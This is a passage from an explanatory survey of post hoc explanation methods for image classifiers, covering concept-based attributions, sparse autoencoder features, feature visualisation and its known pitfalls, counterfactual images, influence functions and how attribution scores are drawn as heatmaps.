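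TCAV produces a score for the concept "striped" but doesn't locate it in the image. Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides both the score and the location by modifying layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the rest to zero, and propagates the remaining relevance back to the pixels.

Suppose a backward pass splits a dog logit of 6 at one layer into 4 for an ear channel and 2 for a fur channel. Propagating each channel's relevance back to the input separately gives two heatmaps, which sum to 4 and 2 if the rules below that layer conserve relevance. Added together, they give the ordinary heatmap. If the channels do respond to ears and fur, the viewer can see which of the two the prediction depended on more.

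*ConEx* instead starts with named concepts. GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model searches the photographs for them. The program keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's images and passes a check on how much of the object the attributes cover. This leaves 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. A concept's direction is the average activation for 100 segments that show the concept minus the average for 100 segments that show other concepts, as in the two-unit example above.

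To locate the concept in a new photograph, the program averages its direction over positions, which leaves one weight per channel, and uses these weights to combine the feature maps:

M = ReLU(Σ weightₕ × feature mapₕ).

The program rescales M to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by a relevance map, so a place has a high value only if the concept is there and the prediction depends on it. The program then adds the resulting maps for all the concepts, weighting each by how much the class probability falls when that concept's region is blanked out.

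One of the paper's tests reveals an image's top-ranked pixels first and measures how quickly the class probability recovers. The table gives the results on ImageNet for different relevance maps, alone and inside ConEx:

| Relevance map | Alone | Inside ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 |
| Integrated Iterated Attributions | 58.39 | 58.96 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | not given | 59.21 |

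The four final scores are close, although the maps alone differ by more than ten points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from restricting the map to recognisable parts of the object rather than from measuring relevance better. But GPT-4o lists what people associate with a hornbill, so the restricted map could miss a photographer's watermark even if the classifier relied on it. So far, the located maps work only for convolutional networks.

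### The same concept from other pictures

A concept direction depends on the pictures used to define it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this dependence by explaining the same scene-classification network twice, first with labelled pictures from ADE20k and then with labelled pictures from Pascal, two of the datasets in Broden.

A simple regression can be used to predict the network's answer from the objects in a picture, but the leading concepts can change with the dataset. For "hockey arena", they were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", the concepts from Pascal included "dog".

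Network Dissection did little better. Of the 123 channels it labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 got very different names. Channel 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. A channel could get two names because it responds to both things, but the name from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other.

TCAV gave two directions for each of 32 concepts, one from each dataset. Both usually separated their own dataset's pictures well, but their average cosine similarity was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Both may work because the concept appears in different contexts in the two datasets. For example, if rocks are mostly by the sea in one dataset and mostly in deserts in the other, the directions might be (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), where the entries stand for rock, sea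 and desert. Each direction finds the rocks in its own dataset, but their cosine similarity is 1/10.

Different directions can still give the same TCAV score, because the score depends only on the sign of the derivative. But a user who has labelled pictures from only one source can't tell whether pictures from another source would give the same score. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using pictures that resemble the network's training data.

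Networks may not use these concepts at all. If a network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub, those should be easier to learn than "bathroom". One study tested this by training linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of an ImageNet network. It compared their precision with that of the scene classifier, on a scale that corrects for how common each label is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. The five leading concepts for "bathroom" were all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself.

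The comparison favours the scenes, because a whole network was trained on them, while only a linear classifier on top of an existing network was trained on the concepts. However, TCAV also uses a linear classifier to find its directions. If that classifier can hardly recognise a bathtub, the direction for "bathtub" is unreliable.

### Concepts that aren't in the picture

People can check the reasons a method gives for a prediction about one photograph by looking at the photograph. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, checked explanations from *post hoc concept bottleneck models* this way. These models keep a trained network up to its last layer, compute a score for each concept direction, and train a new linear layer to predict the class from those scores. A concept's contribution to a prediction is its score times its weight for the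 class.

The experiment used a standard set of about 11,800 bird photographs with 200 species and 112 labelled attributes. The attribute that contributed most to the model's decision was present in the photograph in only 49.3% of test cases, or 55.4% of those the model classified correctly. For example, the top attribute for an American redstart, which has a black throat, was "white throat".

It may be reasonable for an explanation to list "white throat" as a reason for classifying a black-throated bird as a redstart. Suppose "white throat" has a score of −3 because the throat is black, and a weight of −2 for redstarts. The contribution is (−3) × (−2) = +6, and the lack of a white throat is sensible evidence for a redstart. When Aysel and colleagues ranked the concepts by score alone, the top one was present 84.3% of the time. Part of the fault may therefore lie in printing "white throat"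 without its sign, which would mislead readers.

The locations are harder to excuse. Aysel and colleagues drew a heatmap for each concept by weighting the feature maps with its direction, and checked whether the brightest area contained the centre of the right body part. The last column below adds what an area of the same size would achieve if placed at random:

| Share of the image in the brightest area | Contains the right body part | At random |
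|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

For "grey leg", the map covered the whole bird, and for "blue crown" it highlighted the area around the leg. The coarse grid of the last layer partly explains these errors, but probably not the mix-up between crown and leg. Aysel and colleagues attribute the errors to correlations between concepts. Hoofed animals tend to stand on grass, so a direction trained on pictures of hooves can respond to the grass.

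### Whether the concepts add up to the prediction

Concepts can be present, well placed and easy to recognise without accounting for the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja test this directly. If an explanation consists of concept scores and importances, a reader should be able to combine them and get the logit:

predicted logit for class i = Σ importanceᵢₖ × scoreₖ.

They compare the predicted logits with the real ones for all classes, not just the top one. For their main measure, they convert both sets to probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap.

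The measure was first checked on explanations of known quality. The network's last layer is a perfect explanation in this form, with one direction per class, and its error was 0. With random importances, the error rose to 0.862. An older test, which came with ICE, still rated this version as perfect because the test didn't use the importances.

Seven methods then explained a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes, using five concepts per class. The table shows five of these methods, followed by an explanation with random concepts and importances. Each concept can span several directions in MCD and in HU-MCD, which Grobrügge and colleagues developed. The rank correlation compares the order of all the classes.

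| Method | Error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| Random | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

CRAFT nearly always picks the right class, but its error is almost the same as the random explanation's. The error measure penalizes logits of the wrong scale. If the real logits are 10 and 0 and the explanation predicts 1 and 0, the top class is the same, but its probability falls from nearly 100% to 73%. CRAFT's importances measure sensitivity, so treating them as weights on the logits is harsh. Rank correlation doesn't depend on scale, yet it is low for every method, so the methods explain which class won but not how the model ranked the others.

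Kumar and Ahuja think one cause is that most of the methods learn a class's concepts only from pictures of that class. Concepts from husky photographs then have to explain the husky logit for a photograph of a flute. Sparse autoencoders avoid this by using one set of directions for every class. The test applies only to the last layer, where the rest of the computation is linear, though people also look for concepts in earlier layers. It doesn't measure readability either, since the network's own last layer gets a perfect score even though nobody could name its directions.

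### Shapley values for autoencoder features

Once a sparse autoencoder has turned activations into a list of nameable entries, SHAP can be run on the entries as if they were columns in a table. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested this on film reviews. They trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from the autoencoder's entries in GPT-2 Small, and computed attributions for the classifiers. Then they changed the entries inside the language model, one at a time, and measured how each change shifted the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful".

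Agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence that any of them is right. For a classifier with one hidden layer, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed fairly well on which entries mattered, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none of the three did detectably better than chance at identifying whether an entry pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful".

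Xie and Al-Moubayed got a more precise result from pairs of sentences with a known difference. When they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked an entry that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only emotional word, it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many entries.

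The design may make SHAP look somewhat worse than it is. The attributions explain the small classifier, but the effects were measured in the language model, and the two may use the entries differently. The study also covers only one text task and one layer of one small model. Still, researchers often use a small classifier as a stand-in for the larger model, and these results are a reason to check the stand-in with interventions.

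### Building the concepts in

Rudin would avoid these difficulties by using readable models instead of explaining black boxes. She argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Many models usually fit a dataset about equally well, so there is a good chance that one of them is readable. For images, she and her colleagues built ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a picture with prototypes learned in training and uses the similarities to classify the picture. Kumar and Ahuja reply that such models often perform worse than black boxes.

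In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be made interpretable without giving up much. Their team at Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens of text with more than 33,000 concepts and trained an 8-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B, to route its predictions through them. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions, so Kumar and Ahuja's test would find little. The training also included masked words, so hiding a word doesn't take the input off-distribution.

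The company reports average benchmark scores within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer takes up 4% of the parameters, and the loss in performance from adding it didn't grow with model size. The company produced these figures itself and used its own measures of interpretability. Part of each prediction also passes through a remainder without labels, and an exact sum doesn't show why the network gave a concept a high score.

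A concept bottleneck model trains with labels for concepts as well as classes, and predicts the class from the concept scores alone. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used gradient maps, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to see which parts of an image affected each concept score in models that identify birds. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of the maps for "leg colour" highlighted the leg. Every bird of a species had the same concept labels in training, so a network could get "leg colour" right by recognising the species from its head.

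The scores can also carry information that their names don't suggest. Margeloiu and colleagues trained models to grade arthritis from knee X-rays using just one of ten medical concepts. With the tenth concept, a model given only its true value had an error of 0.80. A model that learned the concept and the grade together had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. Because a score is a number, the network can encode severity in the difference between 0.7 and 0.9, even if both count as "yes". Training the two stages separately raised the error to 0.79, but the bird maps still didn't highlight the legs.

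Margeloiu and colleagues caution that saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so the bird maps are weaker evidence than the X-ray errors. Neither result refutes Rudin's position. She wants models that people can follow from input to output, and a bottleneck makes only the last step readable.

Most people who need an explanation have no say in how the model was built, and a patient or an auditor can't replace it. Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to work without retraining because replacing an accurate model is expensive. A traditional concept bottleneck also needs concept labels for its training pictures, which Aysel and colleagues consider too costly for most large datasets. Networks trained with concepts still need post hoc methods, which Margeloiu and colleagues used to find that a network's prediction of "leg colour" wasn't based on the leg.

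## Explaining a model with whole images: synthetic, altered and training images

Some post hoc methods return whole images instead of scores, because people can take in an image at a glance. These methods may synthesise an image that strongly activates part of the network, alter the input until the model classifies it differently, or retrieve the training images that affected a prediction.

### Searching for the image with the highest score

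*Activation maximisation* changes an image to raise a class score or an inner unit's activation, while keeping the network's weights fixed. It usually starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the score or activation with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel in the direction that increases that value, and repeats. Researchers call the resulting picture a *feature visualisation*.

Montavon and colleagues describe three versions of the search. The simplest, for a class c, is

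maximise log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖² over images x,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If 0 stands for mid-grey, a pixel stays grey unless colouring it raises the class probability enough to pay for the penalty. This is why the results are mostly grey with a few edges.

The second version replaces the penalty with a density model p(x), which estimates how probable an image is among real ones:

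maximise log p(c | x) + log p(x).

By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) × p(x) = p(x | c) × p(c). Since p(c) is the same for every image, this search is for the most probable image of class c, to the extent that the two models are accurate.

The third version uses a generator g, a network that turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image:

maximise log p(c | g(z)) − λ‖z‖² over codes z.

The generator's codes come from a bell curve around zero, so this penalty favours common codes. Montavon and colleagues warn that a common code doesn't necessarily produce a common image. The search is also limited to images that the generator can produce.

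They tried all three on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network classified every resulting image with full certainty, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits. The network's confidence therefore doesn't show whether a synthetic image resembles the real members of its class.

### How much realism to impose

Everything that steers the search towards realistic images acts as a *prior*, and its strength affects what the picture can reveal. Suppose a classifier gives the label "zebra" a probability of 0.9 for a zebra, 0.99 for a striped sofa and 0.999 for a certain pattern of static. A weak prior only checks for natural colours, while an accurate one reflects how often each image occurs. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search picks the largest number in each column:

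| Image | No prior | Weak prior (1, 1, 0.001) | Accurate prior (0.01, 0.001, almost 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| Striped sofa | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Static | 0.999 | 0.000999 | almost 0 |

Without a prior, the search returns static. With the weak prior, it returns the sofa, which exposes a fault in the classifier. With the accurate prior, it returns a realistic zebra, so the user doesn't discover the fault.

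Montavon and colleagues say the choice of prior should depend on the purpose. Someone checking a model for faults should above all avoid a prior that is overfitted to some set of images, because the search then mostly maximises the prior and can hide the model's failures. A slightly weak prior, such as a preference for natural colours, may be enough. For someone who trusts the classifier and wants to see what a class looks like, a weak prior is the greater risk, because it lets the search move far from real data.

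Many priors are designed by hand. *SALVE* (2025), which visualises features found inside a network, penalises large pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels, and transforms the image at random at every step. These measures suppress fine, noisy patterns whether or not the model uses them. The static detector from an earlier section gives its highest score, 25,088, to an image that is white where its weights are +1 and black where they are −1. Shifting that image by one pixel reduces the score to around 112 above or below zero. A search that has to keep the score high under random shifts will therefore lose most of the pattern, even though the detector uses nothing else.

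### Synthetic images against photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether these pictures help people predict what a network does. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a feature map in Inception V1, an image classifier, and nine that activated it very little. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, activated the feature map more. Guessing would be right half the time.

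The reference images were either synthetic or photographs from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but they turned out to be more useful:

| Reference images shown | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine highest and nine lowest, 10 participants | 82% | 92% |
| Nine highest and nine lowest, 23 participants | 72% | 91% |
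| One highest only, 23 participants | about 65% | 73% |

In the first experiment, participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, nor did using feature maps that researchers had picked because they were easy to interpret.

The test arguably favours photographs, because the two images to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is a good reply for a user of the model, but less so for someone who wants to separate the effects of two things that always appear together. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a boat on water, only an artificial image can show whether the unit needs the boat or the water.

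*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the test on nine networks and 767 units, collecting over 130,000 responses online. For every network, participants did better with photographs, scoring around 80%, than with synthetic images. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than the oldest one, GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). Adversarial training made a ResNet-50's synthetic images significantly more helpful, but photographs still helped far more.

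They then made the task harder for two of the networks. Participants had to compare photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which are still unusually strong, instead of the most extreme ones. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance. The good scores in the original test therefore show only that participants understood a unit's most extreme responses, which are rare in ordinary use.

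### When feature visualisations mislead

A feature visualisation can also show something unrelated to how a unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, proved this by building such units. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation process. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to

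A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)).

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During a visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut.

The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart, and E classified them correctly 99.49% of the time. When Geirhos and colleagues rewired the whole last layer of Inception V1 in this way, its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They used another technique to make all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. A company could in principle use such tricks to deceive an outside auditor.

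Few networks contain a deliberate trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified Inception V1. In each layer, they compared the activations produced by a class's visualisation with those produced by photographs of the class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualisation was about as different from those photographs as photographs of a completely different class were. Similarity rose only in the last third. A mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a drawing of a cat can differ from a photograph in colour and texture, but this one extended to layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects.

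They also proved that the highest- and lowest-scoring images, together with their scores, say very little about a function in general. Take two models of a pair of pixels, each between 0 and 1:

- f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂
- h = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and h both give their highest output, 1, to two white pixels and their lowest, 0, to two black ones, so their visualisations are identical. But when only the first pixel is white, f outputs 0.9 and h outputs 0.1. For neural networks in general, no method of predicting a network's output from the two extreme images can guarantee better predictions than always guessing halfway between its highest and lowest outputs.

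Like the impossibility theorem for attributions, this is a worst case. Participants in the user experiments did much better than chance with synthetic images, at least for extreme photographs, so visualisations of ordinary networks contain some information. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using them to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

### Diffusion models as priors

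Recent work tries to make synthetic images easier to understand. *VITAL* (2025) found that earlier methods tended to produce highly repetitive patterns. It claims to produce cleaner images, but acknowledges that every method, including its own, has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

Other methods use a *diffusion model*, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for the text prompt whose images most strongly activate chosen units in the classifier, without changing either the classifier or the generator, Stable Diffusion. This gives realistic pictures, but only of things that a prompt can specify. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of a network's inner features are too fine-grained or too hard to put into words for this to work.

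Their own method drops the prompt and the search for a single best image. If p(x) is the probability of an image under the diffusion model and s(x) is the feature's activation, it aims to draw images with probabilities proportional to

p(x) × exp(βs(x)).

Suppose pictures of hearts give an activation of 10 and pictures of leaves give 5, but leaves are 100 times as common. With β = 0.5, hearts are boosted relative to leaves by a factor of exp(2.5), or about 12, so leaves still dominate the results. With β = 1, the factor is about 148, and hearts appear about one and a half times as often as leaves. A larger β therefore favours strong activation over realism.

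Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 random features of DINOv3, a recent image model. Four people and two language models rated, from 1 to 4, how clearly each set of four images for a feature showed a common concept. The people's ratings averaged 2.92 for the new method, 1.95 for a prompt-based one and 1.92 for MACO, an older kind of activation maximisation. All three methods produced images with similar activations.

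These ratings measure clarity, and a strong prior can make pictures clear without making them more informative about the network. The raters also didn't score any photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the earlier experiments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss evidence the model uses if it doesn't look natural.

### Counterfactual images

A *counterfactual* explanation shows how a particular photograph would have to change for the model to give a different answer. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as finding the smallest change that would flip the prediction. For a table of patients this is straightforward: "With a systolic pressure of 125 instead of 150, the model would have put you in the low-risk group."

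The smallest change in pixel values that changes a model's output is usually invisible. For example, moving every pixel by 0.01 is enough to cancel the faint trace that the static detector responds to. The resulting image is a correct answer to the question, but it is also an adversarial example, and the user learns nothing from comparing it with the original because the two look identical.

A generator can prevent this by restricting the search to changes that look natural. StylEx, which Lang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a generator with the classifier's output as one of its inputs, so that the generator learns to produce the details that affect the classification. StylEx then changes the generator's internal settings one at a time and keeps those that change the classifier's score most. The user sees a series of edits that may each alter one visible property.

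Diffusion methods add noise to the photograph and then remove it while steering the result towards the target class. *FiRe* (2026) outlines several ways of doing this:

- DiME uses the classifier's gradient to guide the removal of noise.
- FastDiME saves time by estimating the finished image in a single step, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable.
- ACE, which is unrelated to the concept method of that name, starts with an adversarial search and uses the diffusion model to turn the changes into more meaningful ones.

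Guidance is difficult because the intermediate images are noisy. Oueslati and colleagues point out that many methods need a classifier that works reliably on such images, but ordinary classifiers are trained on clean ones. The edits can also spread to irrelevant parts of the picture. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine them to certain areas. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, also choose a region first, then combine a pruned adversarial gradient with a diffusion model. Their method is meant for ordinary classifiers and doesn't need an adversarially trained one.

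If a classifier relies on invisible patterns, however, a realistic counterfactual shows only the smallest visible change that would flip its prediction, even though a smaller, invisible change would also flip it.

### What the classifier uses and what the generator adds

A generator also changes things that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier judges whether a face is old from wrinkles alone. In the generator's training photographs, wrinkles usually come with grey hair, so the counterfactual for a young face has both. The user might conclude that the classifier relies on hair colour. Testing the changes separately would correct this:

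| Version of the photograph | Logit for "old" |
|---|---|
| Original | −2 |
| Wrinkles and grey hair | 2 |
| Wrinkles only | 2 |
| Grey hair only | −2 |

Adding each change on its own matters as much as undoing it on its own. If either of two changes were enough to flip the prediction, undoing one at a time would make both look irrelevant, as occlusion does with two tumours. Running the generator without guidance from the classifier is another useful control, because any change that still appears, such as smoother skin or a blurred background, comes from the generator.

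As with generated baselines, these tests can't reveal a cue that the generator never changes, such as a hospital's stamp.

Oueslati and colleagues let users switch named concepts on and off. The edits respect correlations between features, which they present as an advantage. This keeps the pictures plausible, but it also makes wrinkles and grey hair more likely to change together. Their method builds the classifier into the generator, so it doesn't explain a classifier that already exists.

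Standard evaluations do little to expose the problem. According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), they have mostly measured how small the change is and how realistic the image looks. A generator that adds plausible but irrelevant details can still score well on realism.

In *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025) take a photograph of another class and copy cells from its feature map into the feature map of the original until the prediction changes. The user sees which part of one photograph replaced which part of the other, such as one bird's beak replacing another's. They avoid generators, which they say may blend features of different classes.

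With a 7 by 7 feature map there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible swaps. Zhang and colleagues consider only cells that lie on the object. If the object covers 20 cells in each photograph, 400 swaps remain. This saves time and makes the explanations easier to follow, but they can no longer reveal that the classifier relies on the background. The mixed feature map may also not correspond to any real image, so the network's later layers may respond to it in unusual ways.

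### Images the model learned from

The simplest way to explain a prediction with training images is to find those whose activations in an inner layer are closest to the input's. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) classes such methods as explaining by case. These *nearest neighbours* show which images the network represents similarly, but they may have had little effect on training. If a dataset contains a thousand nearly identical photographs, removing the one closest to the input would hardly change the model.

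*Influence functions* estimate that effect. Koh and Liang adapted them to deep networks in 2017. The influence of a training image on a test image is

I = −g_test · H⁻¹ g_train,

where each g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The product H⁻¹g_train, with its sign reversed, estimates how the weights would move if the training image counted slightly more. Multiplying by g_test gives the resulting change in the loss on the test image, so a negative number means that the training image helps.

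A model with one weight θ shows how this works. It predicts the same number, θ, for everything, and its loss on an example y is ½(θ − y)². Training on the values 1, 2 and 6 gives θ = 3, and H is 1. For a test value of 4, g_test is 3 − 4 = −1. The influences are:

| Training value | g_train | Influence on the test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | −3 | −3 |

Giving more weight to the 6 would pull θ up towards the test value and lower the loss, while giving more weight to the other two would pull it away. But the 6 would have the largest influence on any test value, because the model fits it worst. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe the same problem in image classifiers, where mislabelled or unusual photographs turn up as the most influential examples for many different predictions. H also becomes very large, with more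 than 10¹⁴ entries for a ResNet-18, which has about 11.7 million weights.

Bacha and George therefore leave out H and use the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which ignores their lengths. A value near 1 means that a training step on one image would also reduce the loss on the other.

A list of influential photographs doesn't show which part of each one mattered. To find out, Bacha and George compute the gradient of the similarity score with respect to the training image's pixels and smooth it with SmoothGrad. This gives a heatmap on the training image that depends on the test image. When a training photograph contained a dog and a person, the heatmap highlighted the dog if the test image showed a dog, and the person if it showed a person.

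They checked the maps on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 pairs of training and test images. For each pair, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of the training image, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, trained the network on the result for one more step, and measured the change in the test loss:

| Pixels kept | Change in loss, top pixels | Change in loss, random pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 |
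| 20% | −0.078 | 0.083 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 |

Keeping the top pixels helped more than keeping random ones at every level from 10% to 60%, so the maps identify useful parts of the training images. But keeping half the pixels helped less than keeping a tenth, and the complete image helped most. The replaced pixels probably disturb the training step, which is the fill value problem again.

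In its most useful result, the method identified a feature that was missing from the test image. Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the corner of the training photographs of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often classified sheep without it as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which didn't explain the error. No heatmap of the test image could have highlighted the missing square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the maps on those images highlighted it.

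An auditor needs the training images as well as the network's weights to do this, and many don't have them. Like other pixel scores, the maps show only where the evidence is. That was enough here because the cause was a plain red square.

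## How scores are drawn as heatmaps

Most post hoc methods for images return scores, which a program has to turn into colours before anyone can read them. This step hardly matters for text, where each word's score can be printed beside it. Nobody can read the 50,176 scores for a 224 × 224 pixel image, so viewers depend on the picture, and two people can draw very different pictures from the same scores.

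### Three channels, one score

A pixel has a score for each of its three colour values, but a heatmap shows only one value per pixel, so the scores have to be combined. Suppose a pixel's scores are 40 for red, −30 for green and −9 for blue. Adding them gives 1, which makes the pixel look unimportant. Taking the largest absolute value, as Simonyan and colleagues did for gradient maps, gives 40.

Summing a pixel's channel scores preserves completeness and shows what the pixel adds to the prediction. But if a model responds to red minus green, the two scores can cancel, leaving the map blank where the model is using colour. Taking the largest absolute value across channels avoids this but loses completeness.

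### Four scores and four pictures

Take four pixels whose pooled scores are −4, 1, 2 and 100. A program usually decides what to do with the sign, may clip extreme scores to a limit, and divides by the largest value left so that the results fit the colour scale. The choices lead to these values:

| Treatment | −4 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, no clipping | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1 |
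| Absolute values, clipped at 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Negatives dropped, clipped at 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Signs kept, clipped at 4 | −1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

On a screen with brightness levels from 0 to 255, the pixels in the first row have levels 10, 3, 5 and 255, so only the last is visible. The pixel that counts against the class is as bright in the second row as the one that counts most in its favour, but it is not visible in the third row.

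### Whether to keep the sign

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, drew their maps in two ways. The *absolute-value* display ignores each score's sign, and the *diverging* display uses different colours for positive and negative scores.

Whether signed or absolute values are better depends partly on the images. In pictures of handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so a positive gradient consistently means evidence for the class. *SmoothGrad* found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, and suggests this is because the gradient's sign depends on the background. Brightening a white ball on a dark background makes it stand out more, while brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it stand out less, so the sign differs even if the model is detecting a ball both times.

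In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) noticed two kinds of negative score. Often negative pixels lie right beside positive ones, probably because the network is detecting an edge and the two sides get opposite signs. These negatives mostly add clutter. Occasionally a whole object is negative, which means it counts against the class, and a viewer needs to see that. They recommend showing experts both signs first and hiding the negatives only if they prove mostly redundant. Sundararajan and Taly argued in *A Note about* (2018) that dropping signs can also make the maps of a trained and an untrained network look alike.

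The order of the steps also affects the heatmap. If neighbouring pixels score 1 and −1, averaging them to smooth the map gives 0, but taking absolute values before averaging gives 1.

### How much to clip

Attributions usually have a few very large values and a long tail of small ones. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues found that an unclipped map of Integrated Gradients for a photograph of a fireboat showed little more than the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. The map highlighted water jets on the left but left out the boat and the jets on the right. Across 63 images, they estimate that a map would have to show about 150,000 of a million pixels to cover 80% of the total attribution.

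They then found the faintest pixel that a viewer would need to see to take in 75% of the fireboat's positive attribution. The top score was about 25 times that pixel's score, so the pixel had a brightness of about 10 and looked black. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible. But clipping also gives the top 1% of pixels the same brightness, so viewers can't tell their scores apart.

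More coverage isn't always better for the user. Five ophthalmologists compared maps for a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. On 87 images, they preferred the unclipped map to the clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped maps missed important features more often, but the clipped maps highlighted more features that the doctors considered irrelevant. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that clipping at the 95th percentile was too much, and suggest letting users adjust the clipping with a slider.

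This conclusion assumes that the doctors' idea of relevance is the right standard. One clipped map highlighted a notch at the edge of the photograph, which is not a sign of disease. The model may have learned that certain cameras produced more pictures of diseased eyes. A doctor would prefer a map without the irrelevant notch, but an engineer looking for faults in the model would want to see it.

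### What normalising hides

Scores of −4, 1, 2 and 100 add up to 99, while scores of −0.004, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.1 add up to 0.099, but dividing each set by its largest value produces the same picture. Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to run from −1 to 1 and acknowledged in a footnote that this hides completeness, but contended that it would not affect how people perceive the maps.

Viewers probably don't add up the brightness of thousands of pixels, but they do compare maps. Scaling each map separately removes any difference in strength between them, as with the husky and flute maps in an earlier section. Dividing both maps by the same number would preserve the difference.

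### Choosing the colours

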